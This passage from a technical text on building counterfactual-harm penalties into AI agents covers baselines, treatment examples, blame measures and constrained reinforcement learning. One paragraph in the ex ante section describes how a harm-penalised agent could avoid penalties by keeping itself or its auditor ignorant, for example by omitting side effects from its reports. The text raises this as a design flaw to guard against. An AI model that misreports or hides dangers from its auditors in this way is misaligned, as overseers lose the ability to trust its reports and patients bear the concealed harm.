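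If a policy is already in use, the designer can compare with it. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) looks for the change to an existing treatment policy that most improves the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm of the change below a limit. Anyone who stays on their present treatment counts as unharmed, so the limit affects only who switches and in what order. In one example, switching a first group from its worst treatment to its best raises the success rate by 0.50, but up to 0.15 of the group would have succeeded only on the old treatment. In a second group, the gain is 0.40 and that share is at most 0.05. The second group switches first because its gain per unit of possible harm is higher (8, compared with 3.3). With this baseline, the agent is penalised for taking away anything that people now have, but not for continuing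 what the institution already does.

Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes with a default utility, which is a level of welfare, instead of with a default action. In their example, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures her, with a utility of 1, but kills her with probability p. If the default is full health, minimising expected harm favours surgery whenever p is below one half. If she has taken the medication for years and is used to it, they consider 0.5 a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so an agent that only minimises harm never operates, however small p is, and can leave her at 0.5 indefinitely. Another weakness of a default based on what people are used to is that it falls as they get used to less.

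### Gifts and debts

Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. The default is to keep them, because she has no obligation to give them away. Let A = 1 if she hands over the clubs and Y = 1 if Bob has them, so that Y = A, and let Bob's utility be Y. Her action and the default are both A = 0, so the harm to Bob is 0.

Richens and colleagues contrast this with a case in which Alice, a clerk in a golf shop, keeps clubs that Bob has already paid for. The equation, her action, the outcome and Bob's utility are the same as before, but Alice now owes Bob the clubs, so the default is A = 1 and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

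The default action also differs between a passer-by and a doctor who both leave a patient untreated. The passer-by has no duty of care, so the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. The doctor should have given treatment 1, so that is the default and the expected harm is 0.3. The designer of an artificial agent can't determine from the causal model which figure applies. That depends on what the agent is supposed to do for people, and Richens and colleagues offer no method for deciding it.

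Philosophers disagree about whether harm needs a stated alternative. Alastair Norcross argues that an act is only better or worse for someone than a particular alternative. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harmed someone. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defending his view that context supplies the alternative. Context often does so in conversation, but a program has no such context, so someone has to specify the alternative.

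### When the default itself does harm

Beckers and colleagues objected that a default action can never count as harmful, and the last row of the table shows a practical consequence. Suppose a hospital routinely gives treatment 2 and the designer makes it the default. The agent then receives no penalty for deaths from allergy, and any positive λ discourages it from switching to treatment 1, even though the penalty was meant to move it away from treatment 2.

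The designer can't detect a bad default from the agent's own harm figures, because they will be low. One check is to treat the default as if the agent had chosen it and measure its harm against another baseline. For example, if the default is treatment 2, its harm relative to no treatment is 0.1. This check can identify a default that injures people, but not one that negligently fails to help them. To find a negligent default, the designer can look for an available action that has a large benefit and little harm relative to it. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, which shows that the default leaves people to die unnecessarily.

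Existing practice can be a poor baseline. Li and colleagues analysed a dataset of synthetic HIV patients, using one fixed treatment as the reference. The choices recorded in the data had an estimated harm rate of 0.383, compared with 0.339 for choosing treatments at random. Their method can also use a baseline policy as the reference. If they had used the recorded policy as the reference, its harm rate would have been zero.

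A baseline policy raises a further problem when the agent acts repeatedly. Li and colleagues compare the agent's action in each state with the one the baseline policy would take there. If an earlier action left the patient in worse condition, the next comparison starts from that worse condition. The penalty therefore covers the immediate loss from each action but misses later losses that result from the patient's deterioration.

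### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that comparisons of harm can form a cycle when there are three options. Their hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The utilities range from 1 for the worst outcome to 6 for the best.

| Option | Outcomes (utility) | Mean utility |
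|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new treatment whenever at least as many patients gain from it as lose.

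1. Strong antibiotics against no treatment: the losers are patients who develop extensive resistance but would otherwise have kept a latent infection. Half of all patients develop it, and at most a sixth of all patients would have died untreated, so the losers make up between 1/3 and 1/2. The doctor switches.
2. Weak against strong antibiotics: the losers are patients who develop multidrug resistance but would have recovered on the strong drugs. They again make up between 1/3 and 1/2, and the doctor switches again.
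3. Weak antibiotics against no treatment: the losers are patients who develop multidrug resistance but would otherwise have kept a latent infection. They make up between 2/3 and 5/6.

So after two switches that each passed the test, the doctor is using a treatment that leaves at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. If she applies the rule once more, she goes back to treating nobody.

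Giving losses more weight than gains breaks the circle only if the weight is large enough. If each patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, 7/12 of patients gain and 5/12 lose at each of the first two switches, so the circle remains until a loss counts 1.4 times as much as a gain. If a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain, the first two switches fail however the outcomes are related.

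Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful if its mean utility is lower than that of the standard of care. Each treatment has one mean, so the comparisons cannot form a circle. A randomised trial can also estimate these means, whereas no trial shows how the same patient would have fared on two treatments. The utilities account for the size of each gain and loss, so the ranking depends on how they are set. Sawant and Stensrud show that if the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 the order reverses, and other scales can produce any order. Their proposal also ties the two treatments with 80% survival, and supporters of this approach in the wider dispute over average comparisons accept that result.

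### Fixed and moving baselines

The circle depends on changing the baseline from one comparison to the next. With no treatment as the fixed default, the harm rates are 0 for no treatment, 1/3 to 1/2 for strong antibiotics and 2/3 to 5/6 for weak ones. Each option then has a single harm rate, so ranking the options by harm rate is transitive and cannot produce a circle.

The doctor's rule also counts harmed patients regardless of how much each one loses, while the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss. A patient who goes from latent infection to extensive resistance loses 2 points, and one who goes to multidrug resistance loses 1. If the outcomes are independent, the expected harm is 2 × 5/12 = 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 25/36 = 0.69 for weak ones. By this formula, weak antibiotics are less harmful, although they harm more patients. The designer has to decide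 which measure to use, but neither produces a circle.

Koch and colleagues reply to Sawant and Stensrud more generally. They construct a similar circle from three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 and 9 in the first, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings of prizes, and the second beats the third, and the third the first, equally often. They argue that each pair is a separate decision problem with its own comparison, so the three results needn't form a single ranking. If the decision-maker evaluates every option against the same full set of options, the ranking is transitive.

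The drawback is that how two options rank can depend on a third option that nobody chooses. With a fixed default, only the default can have this effect. The causal definition of Beckers and colleagues is more susceptible to this effect, since treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16 only because treatment 2 is available.

A fixed default answers the objection about inconsistency, but in Sawant and Stensrud's example it also determines what the agent chooses. All three options have the same mean utility, and each harms some patients relative to either of the others, so the agent chooses the default for any positive λ. If the default is current practice, two hospitals using the same agent and the same evidence will each keep doing what they already do, even if one gives strong antibiotics and the other treats nobody.

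Designers who improve a policy in rounds may be tempted to make each new policy the baseline for the next round. Under the doctor's rule, this brings the circle back. It can't do so if the agent maximises utility minus λ times harm, because every switch then has to raise mean utility. Moving the baseline doesn't let through changes that the original baseline would have ruled out, either. Write U(b) for the expected utility of option b and h(b | a) for its expected harm when a is the default. What a person loses in going from a to c is at most what she loses from a to b plus what she loses from b to c, so

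h(c | a) ≤ h(b | a) + h(c | b)

With b as the default, the agent switches to c only if U(c) − U(b) > λh(c | b). By the inequality, the right-hand side is at least λ[h(c | a) − h(b | a)]. Rearranging gives

U(c) − λh(c | a) > U(b) − λh(b | a)

So c also scores higher than b against the original default a. This holds for single decisions when every round uses the same λ and the same causal model.

A limit on harm gives no such protection. Suppose the agent maximises mean utility on condition that no change harms more than half the patients, and suppose each antibiotic raises the mean slightly. The move to strong antibiotics is within the limit, and so is the move from strong to weak, but together they harm at least two thirds of patients relative to no treatment. Applying the limit to the total change from the original policy prevents this. Scauda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,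 a direct change can replace one that goes through intermediate treatments without lowering the average outcome or increasing worst-case harm.

Moving the baseline also makes mistakes hard to undo. Once a bad policy has become the default, returning to the previous policy counts as harm to everyone who happens to do better under the bad one. But a baseline that never moves becomes too lenient. If the default were still "no treatment" after treatment 1 had become standard, a hospital could withdraw the drug without penalty. It is better to change the default when people become entitled to something new, which may be long after the agent has found a better policy.

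## Judging an action before or after its outcome is known

After choosing a default action, a designer must decide whether to compare the agent's action with it ex ante, based on what the agent could expect when it chose, or ex post, in light of the outcome that followed. The designer must also decide what to compare. An average comparison uses the mean outcome of each action, whereas counterfactual harm compares outcomes for the same individual under each action. Either comparison can be made ex ante or ex post.

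The table gives the loss for each of the two treatments under each combination, with no treatment as the default. The average comparison uses the survival rate of untreated patients, 0.5, as its baseline.

| Treatment and comparison | Before the outcome | After a death | After a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treatment 1, same patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2, average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
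| Treatment 2, same patient | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Before the outcome is known, the average comparison gives no loss for either treatment, because each raises the chance of survival by 0.3. After a death, it gives a loss of 0.5 for either treatment, even though nobody who dies on treatment 1 would have lived without it. Knowing the outcome therefore isn't enough to distinguish the treatments, but comparing outcomes for the same patient distinguishes them even before anyone takes a drug.

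### Why the timing often makes no difference

Suppose an ex ante agent incurs a penalty of λ times the expected harm when it acts, and an ex post agent incurs a penalty of λ times the harm computed after each outcome. If both use the harm formula of Richens and colleagues and have the same correct model, they choose the same action.

1. After outcome y, the ex post agent pays λh(a, x, y). Here h averages the clipped loss over P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y), the probability of each alternative outcome given what happened.
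2. Before it acts, outcome y has probability P(y | a, x), so its average payment is λ × Σ over y of P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y).
3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives P(Y_ā = y*, y | a, x), the chance that this pair of outcomes goes together. The average payment is therefore λ times the clipped loss averaged over all pairs, which is what the ex ante agent pays.

For treatment 2, both agents therefore receive an average penalty of 0.1λ. The result also holds for penalties summed over many steps, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

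### Where the timing matters

The argument assumes that the penalty is proportional to harm. If the agent instead receives a fixed penalty whenever harm exceeds 0.2, Treatment 2 never incurs it ex ante, because its expected harm is 0.1, but incurs it at every death ex post. A penalty equal to the square of the harm also differs between the two, at 0.1² = 0.01 ex ante and an average of 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 ex post. Jensen's inequality gives the general result that, for any function g that curves upwards, the average of g(h) is at least g of the average h. Limits on harm also have thresholds, and the rover experiments described later compare an ex ante limit with an ex post one.

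Even after a patient dies, the harm is still partly an average, because nobody knows whether that patient was robust. A fine for average harm above 0.6 would miss every death on treatment 2, although half of the patients who died would have lived without the drug.

The two agents' penalties also differ when the model is wrong. Suppose the share of allergic patients is 5% in the model but 20% in reality. The ex ante agent then expects a harm of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 from treatment 2 until someone corrects the model. The ex post agent's penalty still averages 0.1λ, because real patients die at the real rate. But observing outcomes can't correct every mistake. If the model wrongly implied that allergic patients are never robust, the computed harm would be 0 after every death, and neither agent would be penalised however many patients died.

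Ex post penalties are noisier than ex ante ones, and a learning agent needs data to average out the noise, whereas an ex ante agent with a correct model does not. On treatment 2 the penalty (with λ = 1) has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so a learning agent needs about 400 patients to estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.01. It needs about 900 if it draws one imagined outcome per patient instead of averaging over the possible ones. Rare harms require far more data: if a harm of 1 occurs once in 10,000 cases, estimating its mean with a standard error of 10% of the mean takes about a million cases.

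Ex post judgements also depend on luck. Suppose two doctors each give treatment 2 to one patient, and one of the patients dies. Ex post, the doctor whose patient died did a harm of 0.5 and the other did none, although both made the same choice on the same information. Ex ante, each did an expected harm of 0.1. The luck averages out over thousands of training cases, but not when an operator decides from a single accident whether to withdraw an agent. Under ex post judgement, an agent that takes a rare but terrible risk may also run for years before anyone penalises it.

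### Clipping before or after averaging

Jensen's inequality also explains why the average comparison misses the harm of treatment 2. Let D be what a patient loses by taking the treatment instead of going without. Clipping at zero is a function that curves upwards, so

average of max{0, D} ≥ max{0, average of D}

The left side clips each patient's loss at zero and then averages, which gives expected harm. The right side averages first, so gains to some patients cancel losses to others. Under treatment 2, D is 1 for the 10% of patients whom the drug kills, −1 for the 40% whom it rescues, and 0 for everyone else. Clipping first gives 0.1, while averaging first gives −0.3, which clips to 0.

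The average of D is expected harm minus expected benefit. If the expected benefit is larger, clipping this average hides all the expected harm. If the expected harm is larger, clipping the average hides an amount of harm equal to the expected benefit. The hidden amount is therefore the smaller of expected harm and expected benefit, which is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

Comparing average outcomes reveals more harm when the comparison is made within smaller groups. Suppose a test identifies the allergic patients. They all die on treatment 2, but half would survive untreated, so the average loss in this group is 0.5. The group makes up a fifth of all patients, so the loss averaged over all patients is 0.5 × 0.2, which is the full 0.1.

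Gelman and Mikhaeil, who devised the roulette example, proposed averaging over each person's possible outcomes before applying the utility function. Koch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any utility used this way recommends the same decisions as some ordinary utility that depends only on the action and its own outcome, so the extra weight on harm has no effect of its own. A designer who wants harm to count for more therefore has to clip before averaging.

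### Blameworthiness and blame

Researchers who formalise moral judgement also work ex ante, because people rarely blame someone for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from how much likelier action a made a bad outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max{0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)}

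P is a probability over causal models and noise values as they seemed before the action. The degree of blameworthiness then allows for the cost of the alternative:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the largest value over all alternatives a′.

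If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing, δ is 1. If losing his life has a cost of 9 and doing nothing has a cost of 0, Bob's blameworthiness is 0.1 when N = 10 and 0.9 when N = 90. A larger N means that the cost of saving Tom excuses Bob less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the right N depends on the situation.

The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In another example, six people die after an agent doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it would have cut the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2 and left the other five's unchanged. If pulling and not pulling have the same cost, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for each of the others.

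With death as the outcome and equal costs, the formula gives 0 for both treatments and 0.3 for leaving the patient untreated. It penalises neglect without needing a default action, but because it clips after averaging, it doesn't distinguish treatment 2 from treatment 1. Changing the outcome to "death from an allergic reaction" raises treatment 2's score to 0.2, which overstates the harm because half of those patients would have died of the disease anyway.

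Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that works case by case. It is the expected degree of responsibility:

degree of blame = Σ over situations of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If treatment and survival are the only variables and no treatment is the only alternative, treatment 2 has a degree of blame for death of 0.1, the same as its expected harm.

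Blameworthiness also comes out too low in groups. A fisherman who rightly expects everyone else to overfish hardly changes the chance that the stock collapses, so his blameworthiness may be far below an equal share. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the whole fleet as one agent, with a blameworthiness close to 1. They think Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide this blameworthiness among the fleet's members, but leave the details to further research.

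A planner can take responsibility into account ex ante without using probabilities. In Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, an agent checks whether each plan might make the agent responsible for a bad outcome. For example, an autonomous vehicle at a junction doesn't know whether a second vehicle has already crossed, and the two will collide if they move at once. The vehicle is responsible ex post only if a collision happens, but the possibility of a collision counts against the plan to move ex ante. Parker and colleagues prove that agents which minimise anticipated responsibility can often rule out the bad outcome, in some cases without communicating. However, this method gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one, so a cautious vehicle could wait at the junction for a long time.

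### Whose beliefs should count

An ex ante measure that uses probabilities depends on whose probabilities they are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. They would judge him by the beliefs he should have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed at the time, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. A third option is to use the doctor's beliefs after the death, when the drug seems a more likely cause. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant.

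Whether an action is judged before or after its outcome is known affects what an artificial agent has reason to find out. Suppose a clinic's agent earns a fee for each patient on treatment 2 and could test for the allergy first. If its penalty is its blameworthiness for death, calculated from its own beliefs and compared with giving no treatment, then treating everyone without testing has a penalty of 0. The agent does best by never testing, because after a test it would either treat everyone and incur a penalty of 0.5 for each allergic patient, or 0.1 on average across all patients, or leave allergic patients untreated and lose a fifth of its fees.

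Penalising expected counterfactual harm doesn't create this incentive as long as the agent's probabilities are correct. The average penalty for treating everyone is 0.1λ with or without the test, and it falls to 0 if the agent tests and withholds the drug from allergic patients. More generally, free information can't lower the best score such an agent can get, because the agent can always ignore the information and receive the same average penalty as before.

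But the agent's probabilities may be wrong, and then using them rewards a different kind of ignorance. An agent whose model has no variable for the allergy expects no harm from treatment 2, and adding the variable would only raise its penalty. An auditor who computes the penalty from a separate model removes the incentive to leave the variable out, but the agent then has a reason to keep the auditor ignorant, for example by omitting side effects from its reports or preferring actions with dangers the auditor doesn't know about. If the auditor uses facts that the agent had no way to discover, the agent can avoid the penalty only by avoiding the action.

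A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to use the probabilities the agent would have had after making every check it had the resources to make. The designer can also include the checks in the default. Suppose the default is to test everyone, then give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to the rest. The probability of survival is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Against this default, giving treatment 2 to untested patients has an expected harm of 0.16, and even a comparison of averages shows a loss.

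### The dispute in medicine

Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether doctors should compare individual outcomes. Both groups consider decisions made before the outcome is known, so the dispute is about what to compare rather than when to judge the decision.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue for comparing outcomes for each individual. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A policymaker who looks at averages may not care which is true. But if the drug also relieves pain, a patient in mild pain would want to take it in the first case and might well refuse it in the second.

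Their main example adds data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. In a trial of the drug, 49% of each sex survive with it and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive and 70% of those who don't.

For men, the argument runs as follows.

1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men.
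2. In the trial, where men take the drug whatever they would have chosen, 49% survive in total. So the 30% who would have avoided it must all die on it.
3. Of those 30%, 70% survive when left alone, which is 21% of all men. The drug would kill them.

The same reasoning shows that the drug kills no women. It saves 28% of women and 49% of men, but kills 21% of men. The trial alone does not show this difference. Mueller and Pearl point out that if doctors could find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, male survival would rise to 70%.

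Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should give the treatment with the higher survival rate among patients who share her patient's known characteristics. No other rule that uses the same information saves more people. If the doctor counts each man killed as three times as important as each man saved (λ = 2), she won't treat men, because the share saved (0.49) is less than three times the share killed (0.21). Male survival then falls from 49% to 21%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

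They also object that nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on an individual, even afterwards, because each patient shows only one of the two outcomes. They argue that supposing the other outcome exists requires believing that the present state of the world completely fixes the future. Combining a trial with data on patients who chose their own treatment also requires the two groups to be alike, which they consider implausible. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two sub-studies had almost identical designs, yet their patients differed at the start, and results for the same drug differed between them.

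Sarvet and Stensrud say that they promote neither approach, though most of their points count against the individual comparison. Their alternative defines harm by mean utility among patients with the same relevant features, as in the tuberculosis example. If policymakers add a penalty for individual harm, "more people will die" in general, because any constraint on maximising survival can only lower it. Nobody can directly observe whether such a policy achieved its aim, because no patient learns what the other treatment would have done, so the policy would force people to live by a metaphysics that they can't verify.

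Mueller and Pearl replied that an analyst who ignores counterfactuals would miss the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* that the analyst could find it in the same data by treating what patients would have chosen as a characteristic to group them by. The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would have avoided it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who would have taken it. They prove that, whenever the two kinds of data can be properly combined, the individual analysis shows that some harm must exist exactly when the average comparison shows harm in at least one of the groups defined by patients' intentions.

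The proof answers Mueller and Pearl's example and leads to good practical advice, which is to let the men decide. 70% of them will then survive, as many as with the hypothetical marker. But the theorem covers only harm that can be proved from the data. Survival rates alone don't prove that treatment 2 causes any harm on either analysis, although the true figure in the model is 0.1. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight to give harm once it is found.

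### What would decide it for an agent's objective

The objection that more people will die is correct whenever the penalty makes the agent choose an action other than the one with the highest survival. Whether that is a reason to drop the penalty depends on what the people affected want. A designer can ask them, and should tell them how many more people would die. For men in Mueller and Pearl's example, any λ above about 1.3 makes the agent withhold the drug, and 28 more men in every 100 die as a result. In the choice between treatments 1 and 2, the penalty causes no additional deaths.

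The objection that nobody can observe what another action would have led to is weaker in a simulator. Dawid and Senn make an exception for a fully deterministic and completely understood system, and a simulator replayed with the same random numbers is such a system. Outside the simulator, the agent's harm estimates depend on assumptions, because outcome data can at best narrow the harm to a range.

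Testing for the allergy first and choosing the treatment accordingly brings survival to 0.96 and harms nobody relative to no treatment. Both camps would recommend that policy, so a designer may achieve more by giving the agent a better test than by tuning λ.

If the trait can't be measured and the case can't be replayed, a positive λ gives up lives that a trial could count in order to avoid deaths that can be attributed to the agent only through the causal model. A λ just large enough to break ties is easy to defend in this situation. A larger one needs the consent of the people whose chance of survival it lowers, and a causal model supported by more than survival rates.

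## Writing the penalty into a planner or a learning agent

Utility minus λ times harm is the objective that Richens and colleagues call the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected V. When λ is positive, it never does needless harm, because any alternative with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm has a higher expected V. This holds in every environment, provided the agent's causal model is right. When λ is negative, the agent seeks out harm.

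### λ as an exchange rate

Suppose a new drug, treatment 3, cures 90% of patients and kills the other 10%. If the fatal reaction is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, the drug's expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and its expected V is 0.9 − 0.05λ. Treatment 1 does no harm, so its expected V is 0.8 for any λ. Treatment 3 has the higher expected V only when λ is below 2.

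The reason is easier to see in a group of 100 patients. Treatment 3 saves 45 who would have died untreated and kills 5 who would have lived, while treatment 1 saves 30 and kills nobody. Switching from treatment 1 to treatment 3 therefore adds 15 rescues and 5 deaths, or three rescues per death. The agent requires at least 1 + λ rescues per death, so it prefers treatment 3 to treatment 1 only until λ reaches 2. Compared with no treatment, treatment 3 gives nine rescues per death, so the agent prefers it to no treatment until λ reaches 8.

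A designer can thus choose λ by asking the people affected how many extra rescues would justify one death caused by the agent, and subtracting one. The penalty also depends on the harm estimate that λ multiplies, which may be inaccurate. The survival rates are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.1 for treatment 3, and at 0.1 the agent stops choosing the drug once λ exceeds 1.

Harm and utility share a unit, so λ has no unit and doesn't need to change if the designer rescales the utility. Li and colleagues instead subtract the harm rate multiplied by a weight β. A harm rate is a probability, so β must be in the units of the outcome, and a hospital that switched from counting years of life to counting months would have to multiply β by 12.

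### Aversion to harm and aversion to risk

Richens and colleagues contrast harm aversion with ordinary caution in an example they call the assistant paradox. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

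| Action | Mean return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply it by K, with K above 1 | $100K | $100K | $8.33 × (K − 1) |
| Make the clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel it | $80 | $0 | $50.69 |

Cancelling harms Alice because she misses out on gains she would often have made. The clever trade causes her no harm, since she ends up $10 richer in every case.

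An assistant that maximises the mean return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant might maximise the mean minus w times the variance. Its best multiple is K = 1/(200w), which scores 1/(4w). The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000w and cancelling scores 80. The trade beats cancelling only when w is below 0.003, and at any such w the best multiple beats the trade. The assistant therefore never makes the trade. As w rises, it lowers K to 1.6 and then, at w = 0.003125, switches to cancelling. An exponential utility function, a standard model of risk aversion, gives the same result because it ranks normally distributed returns in exactly the same way.

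The harm-averse assistant chooses K = 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and makes the clever trade when λ is higher. It never cancels or shrinks the investment. The variance-based objective penalises market swings as though the assistant had caused them, whereas the harm measure compares Alice's return with the return she would have had from the market anyway.

The example also shows that harm aversion doesn't replace caution. Even with a λ of 10, the assistant multiplies Alice's stake by 20, which gives her a 16% chance of losing money and an average loss of about $1,050 when she does. Multiplying the investment brings $13 of benefit for each dollar of harm, and an agent with this λ requires only $11, so it multiplies the stake as much as it can. If Alice can't afford to lose $1,000, her utility function has to reflect that, and λ can then express how much more she minds losses that her assistant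 caused.

### Harm over many steps

For an agent that acts repeatedly, Richens and colleagues put the penalty inside Bellman's equation:

Q_λ(a, s) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | a, s) × [ R(a, s, s′) − λh(a, s, s′) + γ × Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s′) Q_λ(a′, s′) ]

Q_λ(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. The first sum averages over the possible next states s′. The brackets contain the reward and harm penalty for this step, and the discounted value of everything that follows, including later penalties. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary equation for the value of an action.

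The harm at each step is

h(a, s, s′) = Σ over s* of P(S′_ā(s) = s* | a, s, s′) × max{0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}

Here ā(s) is the action the default policy takes in state s, such as the treatment a clinical guideline prescribes for a patient in that condition. S′_ā(s) is the state this action would have led to in the same case, and s* ranges over its possible values. The agent finds their probabilities by abduction, action and prediction, as it does for a single decision. The reward stands in for the person's utility.

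This version is convenient because the penalty applies to each step separately. A designer can subtract λh from every recorded reward and run any standard learning algorithm on the results, much as Li and colleagues do with the harm rate in their two-stage method.

Like the penalty of Li and colleagues, however, the formula for h compares only immediate rewards and so misses delayed harm. Suppose a treatment earns a reward of 0 today, the same as the default. Tomorrow, 60% of the treated patients are in a state where they gain 10, and the other 40% are in a state where they lose 10 whatever action is taken. Under the default, every patient would have received 0 on both days.

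1. Today, the treatment and the default earn the same reward, so h = 0.
2. Tomorrow, a patient in the bad state loses 10 whatever the agent does. The default action in that state also costs 10, so h = 0 again.

With no discounting, the treatment has a mean total of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the agent chooses it at every λ. But the treatment leaves 40% of patients 10 points worse off, which is an expected harm of 4. An agent that counted this harm would refuse the treatment at any λ above 0.5. Richens and colleagues write that their agent avoids actions that raise cumulative reward but bring less than 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. This holds only for harm that appears in the reward of the same step.

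The formula also penalises losses that the patient soon recovers. A vaccination that takes away 1 point today and adds 10 tomorrow leaves everyone 9 points better off, but the agent incurs a penalty of λ for today's loss and refuses to vaccinate if λ is above 9.

The repair for both errors is to compare whole continuations. Let G be the discounted total of the rewards that actually follow, and G_ā the total that the default policy would have earned from the same starting point with the same noise. The harm is then

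H = the expected value of max{0, G_ā − G}

which is 4 for the treatment and 0 for the vaccination.

This takes a lot of computation. Bellman's equation relies on the total reward being a sum of one-step terms, which a total clipped at zero is not. To plan exactly, the agent has to track its own state, the state the default policy would have reached by now, and the running difference between the two totals. A problem with 1,000 states becomes one with a million pairs of states, before counting the differences. Outside a simulator, nobody can observe the second state in the pair, so the agent has to work with a probability distribution over it. The causal model also has to stay accurate over the whole continuation instead of a single step.

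An approximation that needs less computation is to simulate a few steps of each continuation and add an estimated value for the rest. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to infer from an expert's behaviour what the expert was not allowed to do. Applied to harm, one simulated step would be enough for the treatment above, since the bad state has a value of −10. But the estimate is an average, so if all the patients passed through one shared state before their outcomes diverged, that state's value would be 2, and the calculation would again miss the harm unless the simulation ran past the point where they diverge.

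### A fixed weight or a limit on harm

Instead of fixing λ, a designer can fix how much harm is acceptable. The agent then maximises expected utility on condition that expected harm stays at or below a limit ε. A common training method keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight along the way:

λ ← max{0, λ + η × (measured harm − ε)}

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. Harm above the limit raises λ and harm below the limit lowers it. With η = 0, λ never changes, and the method reduces to a fixed penalty.

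A hospital with treatments 1 and 3 and a harm limit of 0.02 does best by giving treatment 3 to a random 40% of patients and treatment 1 to the rest, which produces a harm of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and a survival rate of 0.84. With a fixed λ below 2, the agent gives everyone treatment 3 and breaks the limit. With λ above 2, it gives everyone treatment 1, and 4 fewer patients in every 100 survive than under the best mixture. At exactly 2, both treatments and every mixture of them score 0.8, so the agent has no reason to choose the 40% mixture over the others.

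So the fixed penalty and the limit are nearly equivalent here. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that if some policy keeps strictly within the limits, there are weights at which the best penalised score, with the penalty charged only on harm in excess of ε, equals the best score attainable within the limits. In the hospital the weight is 2 and the score is 0.84. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that the best policies within the limits are always among those that maximise the penalised score at those weights. The two methods therefore give the same answer if only one policy maximises that score, but if several tie, some may break the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread, because the best policy under a limit often has to randomise, whereas a penalised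 problem always has a best policy that doesn't.

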